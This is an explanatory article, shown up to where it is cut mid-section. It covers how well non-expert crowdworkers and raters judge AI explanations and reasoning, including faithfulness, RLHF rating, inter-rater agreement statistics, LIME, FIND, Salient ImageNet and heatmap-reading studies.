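# How reliably non-experts judge whether an AI model's reasoning is sound

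## What non-experts are asked to judge and how their reliability is measured

AI models often give reasons for their answers. A classifier, which sorts texts or images into categories, may list the words that most influenced its decision. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude may justify its answer in a sentence or two, or write a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so researchers and AI companies often pay people without specialist training to judge whether these reasons are sound. The experiments below tested how well such people perform, from crowdworkers who removed words from such lists in 2016 to readers of long reasoning traces in 2026.

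A non-expert is a judge without training in the subject of the reasoning, so a chemist who reads a legal argument counts as one. A crowdworker is someone who takes short paid tasks through an online platform. Non-experts judge highlights (words, image regions or internal features that an explanation method marks as important), rationales (short written reasons) and reasoning traces (the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer).

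### Relevance, validity and faithfulness

The phrase "sound reasoning" can refer to relevance, validity or faithfulness. A feature or statement is relevant if it is a good reason for the answer. A step is valid if it follows from the question and the steps before it. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output.

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and it labels the review "The script is dull. I saw it on Friday" as negative. In its training reviews, people who mentioned Friday happened to dislike the film, and the classifier learned this coincidence. Deleting "Friday" flips the label, while deleting "dull" leaves it unchanged. An explanation that highlights "dull" is therefore unfaithful, even though the word is relevant. One that highlights "Friday" is faithful, though no sensible reader would accept the word as a reason. If the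 program also wrote sentences, it might write "The script is dull, so nothing in the film is any good", which starts from a relevant fact but draws an invalid conclusion, since the acting may be superb. It might also write "Every review that mentions Friday is negative, and this one mentions Friday, so it is negative", which is a valid inference from a false premise.

Definitions of validity vary in strictness. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that some researchers call a step valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. A judge given the looser definition will accept more steps. They also distinguish validity from groundedness (whether a step gets the facts in the question right) and utility (whether it helps to reach the correct answer). An invalid trace can still end in a correct answer.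 In one benchmark they cite, such traces reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

The word "faithfulness" is also ambiguous. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that in this literature it most often means logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which is closer to validity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's internal decision process. Only the latter, causal sense applies here.

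Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that readers cannot judge causal faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to know whether an explanation matched its workings would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings measure plausibility, meaning how convincing the explanation is to a human. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

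The argument seems right for a reader who sees only the explanation. Someone who could edit the film review and rerun the classifier could judge better, but the evidence would then come from the edits. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test for reasoning traces, in which a evaluator changes a step that should matter and checks whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. These tests also rely on assumptions, and their results differ between tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

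In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) compared human reasons with the behaviour of models by deleting parts of texts. They trained classifiers on six collections of texts, including a set of 2,000 film reviews, in which the words or sentences that justified the correct label were marked. Sufficiency is high when the classifier is about as confident in its answer with the marked words alone as with the whole text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the marked words are removed. For example, if a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on a full film review and 0.93 without the marked word "dull", comprehensiveness is 0.02. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, the human markings scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on comprehensiveness, where the maximum is 1. In five of the six collections, they were also less sufficient for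 RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

Those scores need careful interpretation because a classifier that returns "no personal attack" even for a blank text will make an empty set of markings look sufficient. Carton and colleagues recommend a correction for this. Even so, their results give little support to the practice of grading a model's highlights by how closely they resemble human ones. The resemblance shows that the highlights are relevant, but their faithfulness still has to be tested.

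### Who the judges are

Most of the judges come from a few places, including Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a fairly typical Prolific sample of US or UK residents who spoke English as a first language, had at least some college education and had approval ratings of 95% or more on earlier tasks. They were paid $12 an hour.

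AI companies have recruited along similar lines, with more screening. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, and used their ratings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used both Upwork and Mechanical Turk for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges. Neither company's stated criteria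 included skill at finding flaws in arguments.

The Anthropic researchers told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though they could have found the error by clicking once.

### How ratings enter training

Both companies collected these ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. Ouyang and colleagues followed three steps. First, contractors write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Next, contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts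 the language model to raise the scores, with a penalty for diverging too far from the model produced in the first step.

The usual reward model, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, gives every answer a single number and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B.

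A gap of 0 between two answers' scores means a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the gaps best fit the raters' choices. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is only the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong. If raters tend to choose the more persuasive of two bad arguments, the reward model will give persuasive bad arguments high scores.

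As of 2026, according to Lambert, developers train models for mathematics and similar work largely with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution, and they use preference ratings for general behaviour. Professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, mixed in unknown proportion with ratings from other AI models. Human judgment still matters most where no program can check the result, which is also where a rater's mistakes are hardest to detect.

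Feedback can apply to an answer as a whole or to each step leading to it. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer, but this rewards solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human labellers to give feedback on steps, marking each one as positive, negative or neutral. These labels did not measure validity alone, because a positive label meant "correct and reasonable" and a step could be marked neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. The researchers used labels only up to the first incorrect step, which kept the labelling work about the same as deciding whether the whole solution was correct.

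The effort yielded 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on these step labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many candidate solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions. The step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one. This comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size and make-up. Step feedback also did better in a more controlled comparison on smaller models, but those labels came from a large reward model, not from people.

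### Agreement and chance

Researchers seldom have an answer key for reasoning, so they commonly report how often judges agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time; Anthropic found about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. Two people who flip coins to choose between two answers would agree half the time, and raw percentages make no allowance for that. Cohen's kappa does:

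κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, OpenAI's figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Anthropic's to 0.26.

Chance agreement rises sharply when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each read 100 reasoning steps, each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 86. If each had accepted 90% of the steps at random, they would be expected to both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The raters both accepted 83 steps and both rejected only 3, while each rejected 7 that the other accepted, so they barely agreed on which steps were flawed.

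Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales with more than two values. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three doctoral students in political science, independently labelled texts from 14 published studies. They agreed 88% of the time on fiscal policy and 89% of the time on whether a text portrayed Western dysfunction, but alpha was 0.73 for the first and 0.39 for the second, because fewer than 14% of the labels for the second were positive. When one label is rare, a small change in the ratings can also change these scores a lot. In the invented case above, one more jointly rejected step, with each rater's total unchanged, would raise kappa from 0.22 to 0.33.

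Agreement between raters, whether or not it is corrected for chance, does not measure their accuracy. Low agreement limits how accurate they can be on average, but high agreement is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. When two raters give opposite verdicts on a step that is either sound or flawed, exactly one of them is wrong. The 14 disagreements in the example therefore mean at least 14 errors between the two raters, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 93%. The 86 agreements don't guarantee a similar minimum. If both raters fell for the same tricks every time, they could be wrong on all 86, and their average accuracy would be 7%.

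Low agreement may also result from an unclear question. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague instructions for one of their tasks, agreement among the same three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

### False acceptance and majority votes

With an answer key, researchers can count errors directly. The errors that matter most here are wrong answers or flawed arguments that judges accept. Researchers can report these as the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accept, or as false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The table shows results for a hypothetical judge, who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, on two batches of 100 answers.

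| Batch | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False positive rate | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 72 | 10 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/82 = 12% |
| 20 right, 80 wrong | 18 | 40 | 40/80 = 50% | 40/58 = 69% |

The judge is equally gullible in both batches, yet false trust is nearly six times higher in the batch where wrong answers predominate. A false-trust figure therefore means little without the share of wrong answers in the material, and that share is often the experimenter's choice. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, deliberately gave their labellers wrong solutions that their best reward model had rated highly. (They use "false positive" differently, for a solution that reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning.)

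A common remedy for unreliable judges is to hire several and take a vote. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But a larger panel does worse on material that fools most people, where each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a panel of five reaches the right verdict about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15%.

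Five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 84% by majority vote if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that each judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The judges still average 70%, but a majority vote of five reaches only about 75%. Adding judges cannot raise it above 75%, because the majority is wrong on nearly every misleading item. Nakamura and colleagues found signs that difficulty is shared in this way, since the texts that divided the three doctoral students also produced more disagreement among 165 crowdworkers. Disagreement does not establish that people err in the same direction, but it suggests that difficulty lies partly in the items, which is enough to break the assumption of independence.

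Anthropic chose not to filter its crowdworkers by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked one. This is reasonable for scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out when developers fit a reward model to tens of thousands of choices. But if many workers share a preference, such as one for answers with official-looking links, the reward model learns it too.

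## Crowdworkers deciding which features a classifier should not use

A classifier can score well on a test by relying on features that are irrelevant to its task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to distinguish between posts from an atheism forum and a Christianity forum in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but it relied partly on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism forum.

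Anyone who saw that list would know that "Posting" is a bad reason to call a text atheist. Judging relevance in this way takes no knowledge of machine learning. Several groups of researchers have paid crowdworkers to judge the relevance of words, phrases and parts of images, and some then changed the classifier based on those judgments.

### How LIME finds the words behind a prediction

The workers first need to see which words the classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues built a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) for this purpose. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. LIME takes one document, makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then looks for a set of word weights, w, that predicts those outputs from the words that remain, by minimising

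Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is one of the damaged copies, and f(z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label for that copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each original word still present and a 0 for each missing one, so w·z′ is the sum of the weights of the words present. The factor π(z) makes copies closer to the original count more. LIME allows only a few words to have nonzero weights, and those words are the explanation.

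Suppose the classifier gives a message a 0.90 probability of being about atheism, and the probability falls to about 0.50 in copies without "Posting" and to about 0.85 in copies without "God". LIME would then give "Posting" a weight of roughly 0.40 and "God" a weight of roughly 0.05, and a reader could see that the classifier relied on the wrong word.

The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only near that one document. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how faithful such weights were on simple classifiers of product reviews. These used at most ten words per review, and the researchers knew which ones. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The religion classifier was of a more complicated kind, for which there is no known set of correct words to compare against.

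Nobody can read an explanation for every document, so the researchers also wrote a procedure, submodular pick, that chooses a handful of documents whose explanations together cover the most influential words with little repetition.

### Choosing between two classifiers and repairing one

For their first experiment on Mechanical Turk, Ribeiro and colleagues used two versions of the religion classifier. They trained one on the original posts and the other on posts with many of the misleading words removed by hand. To find out which was really better, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

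| Training data | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who looked only at the usual test would have wrongly chosen the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages.

The workers had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each read six documents alongside both classifiers' explanations, which contained at most six words each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler explanation method, and submodular pick with a random choice of documents, using 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and submodular pick together.

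All 400 participants judged the same pair of classifiers, so the result generalizes much better to other people than to other classifiers. The difference between the two was also unusually obvious. Workers would probably find it harder to choose between classifiers that both relied on plausible words.

In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten workers each read ten documents with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier, producing ten in total. They then showed each classifier to five new workers, which produced 50 more, and repeated this step to produce another 250. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round.

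Accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, and the differences between the classifiers shrank. The workers did not know those pages existed, so they could not have tailored their choices to them. The improvement is therefore strong evidence that the deletions helped on balance. It does not show that every deletion was right, since a worker who deleted twenty misleading words and five useful ones could still have improved the classifier.

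Ribeiro and colleagues also reported high agreement on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed over three rounds with submodular pick, 174 were removed by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. The 68 unanimous choices are much better evidence of shared judgment than the 174. Three rounds of ten documents with ten words each could show at most 300 different words, so the workers removed at least two-thirds of what they saw. If ten people removed words at random at that rate, at least half of them would remove any given word about 92% of the time, and all ten would remove it less than 2% of the time. This comparison is rough because workers in later rounds saw different words from one another.

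What the judges were shown seems to have mattered more than their skill. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still missed the serious problems in the data. Many researchers also missed them and published classifiers that would not work on other texts. The crowdworkers could see the words the classifier relied on, and they needed only ordinary knowledge to pick out the ones it should not use.

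A third test in the same paper used graduate students instead of crowdworkers. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Before seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the classifier, 10 of the 27 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these students because the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations, so the result cannot be generalized to crowdworkers. The students also answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, and some may have thought harder the second time.

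### Switching off features in a neural network

Deleting words from the training data works for any classifier, but a neural network also combines words into internal features. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) asked crowdworkers to judge these features directly. Each network had 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. Crowdworkers saw each feature as a word cloud, with the phrases that activated it most strongly in the largest type.

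For each question, ten workers said which class the phrases suggested, with answers such as "Christianity", "atheism" or "it could be either". They did not have to work out how the network used the feature, which readers of highlighted text often misjudge. A program compared the majority's answer with the class that the feature supported in the network, and switched the feature off if the two differed.

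The switch is a small change to the network's last step:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

In this formula, f is the list of 30 feature values, W holds each feature's weight for each class, and b is a set of constants. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, p. The mask Q is a grid of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Replacing a feature's column of ones with zeros removes that feature's influence on every class. The researchers then retrained the last step so that the remaining features' weights could adjust.

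The researchers first tested whether workers gave higher ratings to more useful features. Workers rated the features of networks that sorted restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and the researchers divided the features by average rating into three groups of ten. They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It scores each class by combining the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of guesses for that class that are correct, then averages the class scores. The full networks scored 0.732. Removing the ten best-rated features lowered the score to 0.676, removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and removing the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. The order was the same for product reviews with four categories, but there even removing the worst-rated features slightly lowered the score.

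The drop in performance is a better test of the judges than agreement, since it does not depend on their opinions. The result did not hold for another kind of network, which reads text in both directions and whose features are harder to summarise. On the restaurant reviews, removing this network's ten best-rated features left the score almost unchanged (0.798 against 0.799), and removing the middle ten lowered it more (to 0.785). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspected that the word clouds did not represent those features accurately. If so, the workers may have judged the phrases in the clouds well and still given useless advice about the features.

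#### Success on religion

For the main test on new data, the researchers returned to the topics of atheism and Christianity. They trained networks on 20 Newsgroups, this time without headers and footers, and tested them on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Based on workers' answers, they switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts.

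Many of the prominent words that the classifier originally linked to atheism were personal names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These people posted often in one forum, so their names helped the classifier on the original test but not on other text. We would therefore expect it to do slightly worse on the original test, as it did, if the workers had removed the right features.

The gains were smaller where the training data had no such obvious flaw. In networks trained on reviews of clothes, workers' answers led to the removal of six features. One responded to phrases like "my … year old", which often appeared in positive reviews because parents described their children's delight. Removing the six features raised macro F1 on music reviews only from 0.695 to 0.701.

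#### Failure on abusive language

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. Another detected abusive texts, using a dataset that earlier work had found to be biased against women, so classifiers tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. The researchers firmly instructed the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

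The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls 20% of all harmless texts abusive, but 30% of those that mention women and 15% of those that mention men. The false positive gap is the sum of the two differences from the overall rate, 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The false negative gap does the same for abusive texts that the classifier misses. (A false positive here is the classifier's error, not a judge's.)

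| Task and measure | Original networks | Workers' choices | One annotator with a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: false positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse: false negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not: false positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive or not: false negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
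| Abusive or not: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The workers' choices made the surgeon-and-nurse networks fairer but made the abuse detectors more biased, including on a separate collection of comments.

Many features in the abuse detectors responded to phrases that were both insulting and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". A worker who sees a word cloud of such phrases and has to choose between "abusive", "non-abusive" and "it could be either" will naturally choose "abusive". That agrees with how the network uses the feature, so the feature stays. The answer is reasonable, and a majority vote only confirms it, but keeping the feature is bad because it also raises the abuse score of harmless texts about girls.

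Mixed features cannot be the whole explanation, though. The surgeon-and-nurse networks also had them, with phrases such as "his surgical expertise", and workers generally kept those too, yet the bias fell. Perhaps the abuse detectors had fewer clean features, so retraining shifted more weight to the mixed ones, but the experiment does not establish this.

The researchers then asked one annotator to switch off every feature whose prominent phrases included a gendered word, whatever else it detected. This removed 18 of the 30 features in the abuse detectors, compared with 12 under the workers' choices. Both gaps fell below their original levels, and macro F1 dropped by four points. The annotator had a better rule than the workers, which the researchers wrote only after seeing what had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that the annotator had better judgment.

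### Core and spurious features of images

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) applied the same kind of judgment to pictures on a much larger scale. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which developers have used for years to train and test image classifiers. The project set out to find which features a network used for each class and which of those were spurious, meaning that they tended to appear with the object but were not part of it. Fingers, for instance, are spurious for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi called the remaining features core.

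The researchers began with a network trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because people usually find the internal features of such networks easier to recognise. For each class, they selected the five features that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. Crowdworkers saw the five images that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps with the relevant region in red, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate whatever the feature detected. They were also given a definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary pictures of the object. The workers said whether the red region fell on the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

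Five workers judged each feature. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers recorded the feature as spurious. They admitted only workers with approval ratings of at least 95% and 1,000 completed tasks, paid them about $8 an hour, and rejected short or generic reasons.

Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes and 1,160 features, of which the workers judged 160 to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. Across the combined 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, workers judged 4,370 to be core and 630 spurious. They judged at least one feature spurious in 357 classes, and all five features spurious in 15 classes.

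#### What the validation rates measure

Singla and colleagues then ran another crowd study to validate the dataset. For each feature, workers looked at heatmaps for 15 of the 260 images in a class that activated it most strongly, and said whether the red regions kept falling on the same thing. The majority said yes for 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones.

The second group of workers checked whether a feature that highlights, say, water in five pictures also highlights water in many others. They did not check whether the feature was correctly labeled core or spurious, and a feature with the wrong label could still pass their test perfectly. These figures therefore don't show what share of the labels are correct.

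There is no accuracy figure for the labels, because the majority's answer is correct by definition. A three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. In the text experiments, a classifier's performance on new web pages provided a check that didn't depend on the workers' opinions, but here there is nothing outside the vote to compare it with.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one of the close votes, for the class Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat. Three workers said that the feature highlighted the mountain behind the animal. The other two wrote that the red region was on the ibex itself, and one of them specified its leg and head. The workers disagreed about which part of the image the heatmap highlighted, so those who were wrong had misread the display rather than misunderstood what counts as part of the animal.

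The wording of the question also affected the answers. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers correctly followed this definition when they called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. The researchers changed the definition to ask whether the feature was part of the object, which makes limbs core. Agreement among workers could have been high under both definitions, even though they give limbs opposite labels.

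Even the final definition does not quite identify the features a classifier should avoid. In Singla and colleagues' matchstick example, the flame counts as spurious because it is not part of the stick. But a flame can be bright enough to hide the stick, and it is then good evidence that a match is there. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class. Flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Workers can use common knowledge to judge whether a feature is part of the object, but whether the classifier should use that feature depends on where the classifier will be used.

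Wang and colleagues provide some outside evidence that the labels are useful. They ranked the images in each of the 357 classes by how strongly the spurious features appeared, and tested 89 image classifiers on the top and bottom of each ranking. Accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on the images where the features were weakest. So the features the crowd labeled spurious affect many classifiers, including ones built quite differently from the network used to find those features. This does not test whether the crowd could tell spurious features from core ones, because classifiers would presumably also do worse when a core feature, such as a dog's legs, was not visible.

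### Lay judgments of model features in 2025 and 2026

More recent crowd studies have tended to ask simpler questions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether short descriptions such as "lizard" matched what activated individual units in an image classifier. Earlier studies had shown workers the images that activated a unit most and asked how well the description fitted. A description can score well this way even if it fails on all the other images. Oikarinen and colleagues instead gave workers 15 images at a time and asked them to select those that contained the described thing. The researchers then calculated how closely the selections followed the unit's activity.

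Workers only have to answer a question about a picture, because the computer handles the question about the model. This also allowed a direct check on the workers' accuracy. In a trial with five units and unambiguous concepts, individual workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels 13% of the time. Some of those disagreements may come from problems with the labels, since Wang and colleagues cite corrected labels showing that 14% of ImageNet's validation images contain several objects.

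Most concepts are rare, so even a 13% error rate can make most of a worker's selections wrong. If 100 images in 10,000 contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate will correctly select 87 of them and wrongly select 1,287 others. Even when two workers independently select the same image, the chance that it contains a lizard is only about 31%. To correct for this, Oikarinen and colleagues combined the workers' answers with another AI model's estimate of how likely each image was to contain the concept. This reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings, though the final verdict then depends partly on that model.

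Comparing 1,000 descriptions with this method cost $720. The paper warns that a crowd may favour simple descriptions over better ones that require specialist knowledge, because workers cannot select images of things they do not recognise. The 13% error rate comes from concepts chosen for clarity, so the rate on harder ones is likely to be higher.

People had an even smaller role in *SpurLens* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text. The system searched for spurious cues automatically, and human annotators checked whether a cue was present in a sample of images. They agreed with the system's object detector about 93% of the time on one image collection and 89% on another.

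Researchers who still ask people which features to discard do not always use crowdworkers. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, recruited six computer science graduate students. The students marked the concepts that seemed spurious in classifiers designed to base their decisions on recognisable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach". One classification task was to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually, but not always, matched the bird. The important measure is accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, for example water birds photographed on land.

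For one type of classifier, removing the marked concepts raised this accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4%. For another type, which had only 10 to 30 concepts, removing them lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this second classifier had relied so heavily on backgrounds that it had learned little else. When they used the students' choices to reweight and alter the training images and then retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 51.9%. Deletion and retraining used much the same student judgments, so a poor result after deletion does not by itself show that the students judged poorly.

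They also replaced the students with a language model, which marked spurious concepts from their names alone. After the same retraining, accuracy on the worst-served group reached 58.3%. Results with the students varied widely from session to session, so the difference is not good evidence that the language model judged better, but the model seems to have been an adequate substitute on this task. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that originally relied on a person's judgment. A program scores each feature by how much it contributes to detecting the unwanted signal and removes the highest-scoring ones.

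People who explore a language model's features without a fixed question need more preparation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) held a two-hour video call with each participant. Participants first learned what a sparse autoencoder is (a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features), practised on an example model and answered questions to show that they could read the displays. They then examined a news classifier and looked for features linked to its predictions and mistakes.

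## Reading highlighted words as a guide to what a model does

The crowdworkers who pruned classifiers mostly judged whether a word or image region ought to matter, but people also use highlights to learn what did matter to a model. For text, the usual display is a heatmap, which colours a word more deeply the more it influenced the prediction. Readers' impressions depend on the colour, but also on the length of the word and their own view of the text. Highlights have rarely helped readers predict what a model will do.

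### How readers interpret a heatmap

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to read heatmaps of 150 short sentences from online reviews. They told the workers that a model was classifying the reviews by sentiment and that redder words had more influence on the model. The workers rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

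There was no model behind the colours. The researchers gave every word a random value and drew new values for each worker. They then analysed about 7,400 ratings with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which in simplified form is

η = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(place in the session) + … + u + v

η is a worker's underlying impression of the word's importance, and six cut-off points on η convert it into a rating from 1 to 7. Each f is a curve estimated from the data. u allows for workers who rate everything high, and v for sentences that attract high ratings. If workers relied on colour alone, every curve except the first would be flat.

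Colour had by far the largest effect on the workers' ratings, so they did use the map. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seemed more important because they had larger coloured boxes, though this doesn't explain the fall. Ratings rose gradually over the session and were lower in longer sentences. Workers also rated a word of a given shade lower when other words in its sentence were redder.

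The workers' own beliefs also affected their ratings. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same colour, as if they were partly reporting which words they would have relied on themselves. One worker gave a red full stop a 3, explaining that there seemed to be no reason for it to be important. But a classifier may well rely on full stops, and heatmaps are useful largely because they can reveal such oddities, which readers will miss if they discount surprising highlights.

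Because the values were random, these effects must come from the readers. In a real model's heatmap, long words might be redder on average, perhaps because they carry more meaning. Highlighting methods also have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes one that strongly favours the start of a text. A reader who had noticed such a pattern could reasonably expect certain words to matter. Random colours have no such pattern that could explain why a reader would rate the longer of two equally red words higher.

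The workers' reliance on sentiment may still be defensible, since a reader who distrusts a heatmap has some reason to fall back on what classifiers usually do. That doesn't justify ratings that drift upwards over a session. However, the study can't show how many ratings were wrong, because there is no correct score out of seven for a given shade of red.

### Replications and the effect of neighbouring words

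Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random colours. They also tested 60 people on English reviews with colours from a real sentiment model. They calculated these colours using integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank starting point to the actual text.

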